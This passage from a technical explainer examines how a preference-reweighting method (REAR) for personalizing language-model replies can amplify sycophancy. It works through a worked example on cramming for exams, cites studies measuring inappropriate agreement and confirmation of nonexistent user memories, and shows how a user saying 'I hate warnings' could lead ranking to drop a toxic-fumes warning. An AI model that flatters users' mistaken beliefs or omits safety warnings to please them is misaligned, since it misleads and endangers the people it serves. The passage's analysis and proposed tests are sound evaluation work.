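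Adding an instruction to both prompts not to comment on the user's preferences should make replies that restate them rarer in the pool. One can also leave restating sentences out of the preference term when ranking, but this requires a rule for recognising them, and they would still have some influence on the sentences that follow. The instruction is therefore worth trying first.

### A stated opinion used as preference text

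REAR treats a user's tastes and beliefs in the same way. A good answer should respect a taste, such as "I dislike learning through games." But if a user who asks how to prepare for an exam says "I'm convinced that cramming the night before is the best way to prepare," the answer should correct that belief.

In an invented example, a reply that recommends spreading the work over several weeks has a log-probability of −45 under the question-only prompt and −47 under the full prompt, so its preference term is −2. A reply that endorses cramming has log-probabilities of −60 and −58, so its preference term is +2. At λ = 1, the correct advice scores 11 points higher. The endorsement scores higher once λ exceeds 3.75, and at λ = 20 its lead is 65 points.

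The effect may not always go this way. A reply could begin "Although you're convinced that cramming works" and then disagree. That reply is also strong evidence that the user stated the belief, so its preference term may be large too. Reweighting amplifies whatever the model already tends to do when it sees the opinion, which is often to agree.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency with 3,298 messages from particular synthetic users, written to invite agreement. They counted agreement as a failure only when the user's claim needed correction, qualification or resistance. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A conversation with personal content raised the rate even when the conversation came from a different user,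 while long analytical text without such content lowered it slightly. The automated grader matched human experts' judgments on 93% of 99 held-out examples.

In long conversations, moving personal information next to the question helps the model follow a preference, but in these experiments the same position also produced the most inappropriate agreement.

The effect varies by model, however. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also found that profiles built from a user's earlier conversations were associated with more agreement, but it found no increase in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because that model builds the profiles poorly. Developers should therefore test the model they use.

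Both studies changed the prompt's content without reweighting it, so they correspond to λ = 1. The closest test of reweighting is He and colleagues' experiment with false contexts such as "Math is not real", which reduced accuracy only slightly. But few of the answers would depend on the false statement, and the weight was far below REAR's usual 20. It is still unknown whether a λ of 20 would greatly increase agreement with a user's mistaken belief about the question itself, though the formula gives reason to expect it.

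The candidate pool would offer little protection. If a profile made 7% of the responses to each question inappropriately agreeable, 69% of pools of 16 would contain at least one such response that the score could select.

To test whether reweighting increases agreement with the user, a developer can reverse the user's stated belief and keep the question the same. *PersistBench* (2026) describes suitable questions as having a proper answer that is neutral, factual and independent of the user's beliefs. For each question, the developer would write one preference text that states a belief and another that states its opposite, sample responses with each, and combine the responses into a single pool. The program then selects from this pool twice, scoring with a different text each time. The advice should be the same both times. If it changes more often at the chosen λ than at λ = 1, reweighting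 is increasing agreement. The test should include correct beliefs, since a model that contradicts everybody would also be a failure.

*OP-Bench* (2026) adds two cases that a test of factual claims would miss. A model may endorse an exaggerated value judgment, or it may confirm a nonexistent memory of the user. The second case matters if another model writes the preference text, because an invented preference would receive the same weight as a real one.

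The best remedy is to keep opinions out of the contrast. If a belief is relevant to the question, it can go into both prompts, leaving only tastes in the preference text. With b for the belief, the score becomes

S(y) = log π(y | q, b) + λ × [log π(y | q, b, p) − log π(y | q, b)]

The belief still affects the answer, but λ no longer multiplies its main effect. Some sentences are hard to classify. For example, "I don't trust doctors" could be a reason to suggest a different source of advice or a belief that the answer should challenge. A weight of 1 is the cautious choice in such cases.

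Putting a safety rule into both prompts isn't enough, because the rule then affects a reply's score only through the relevance term, which has little influence at λ = 20. If a user asks how to combine two cleaning products and adds "I hate warnings", a reply that leaves out a warning about toxic fumes would probably have a larger preference term than one that includes it. The program should therefore discard replies that fail a safety or accuracy check before it ranks the rest. If none pass, it should generate a new answer without the preference text.
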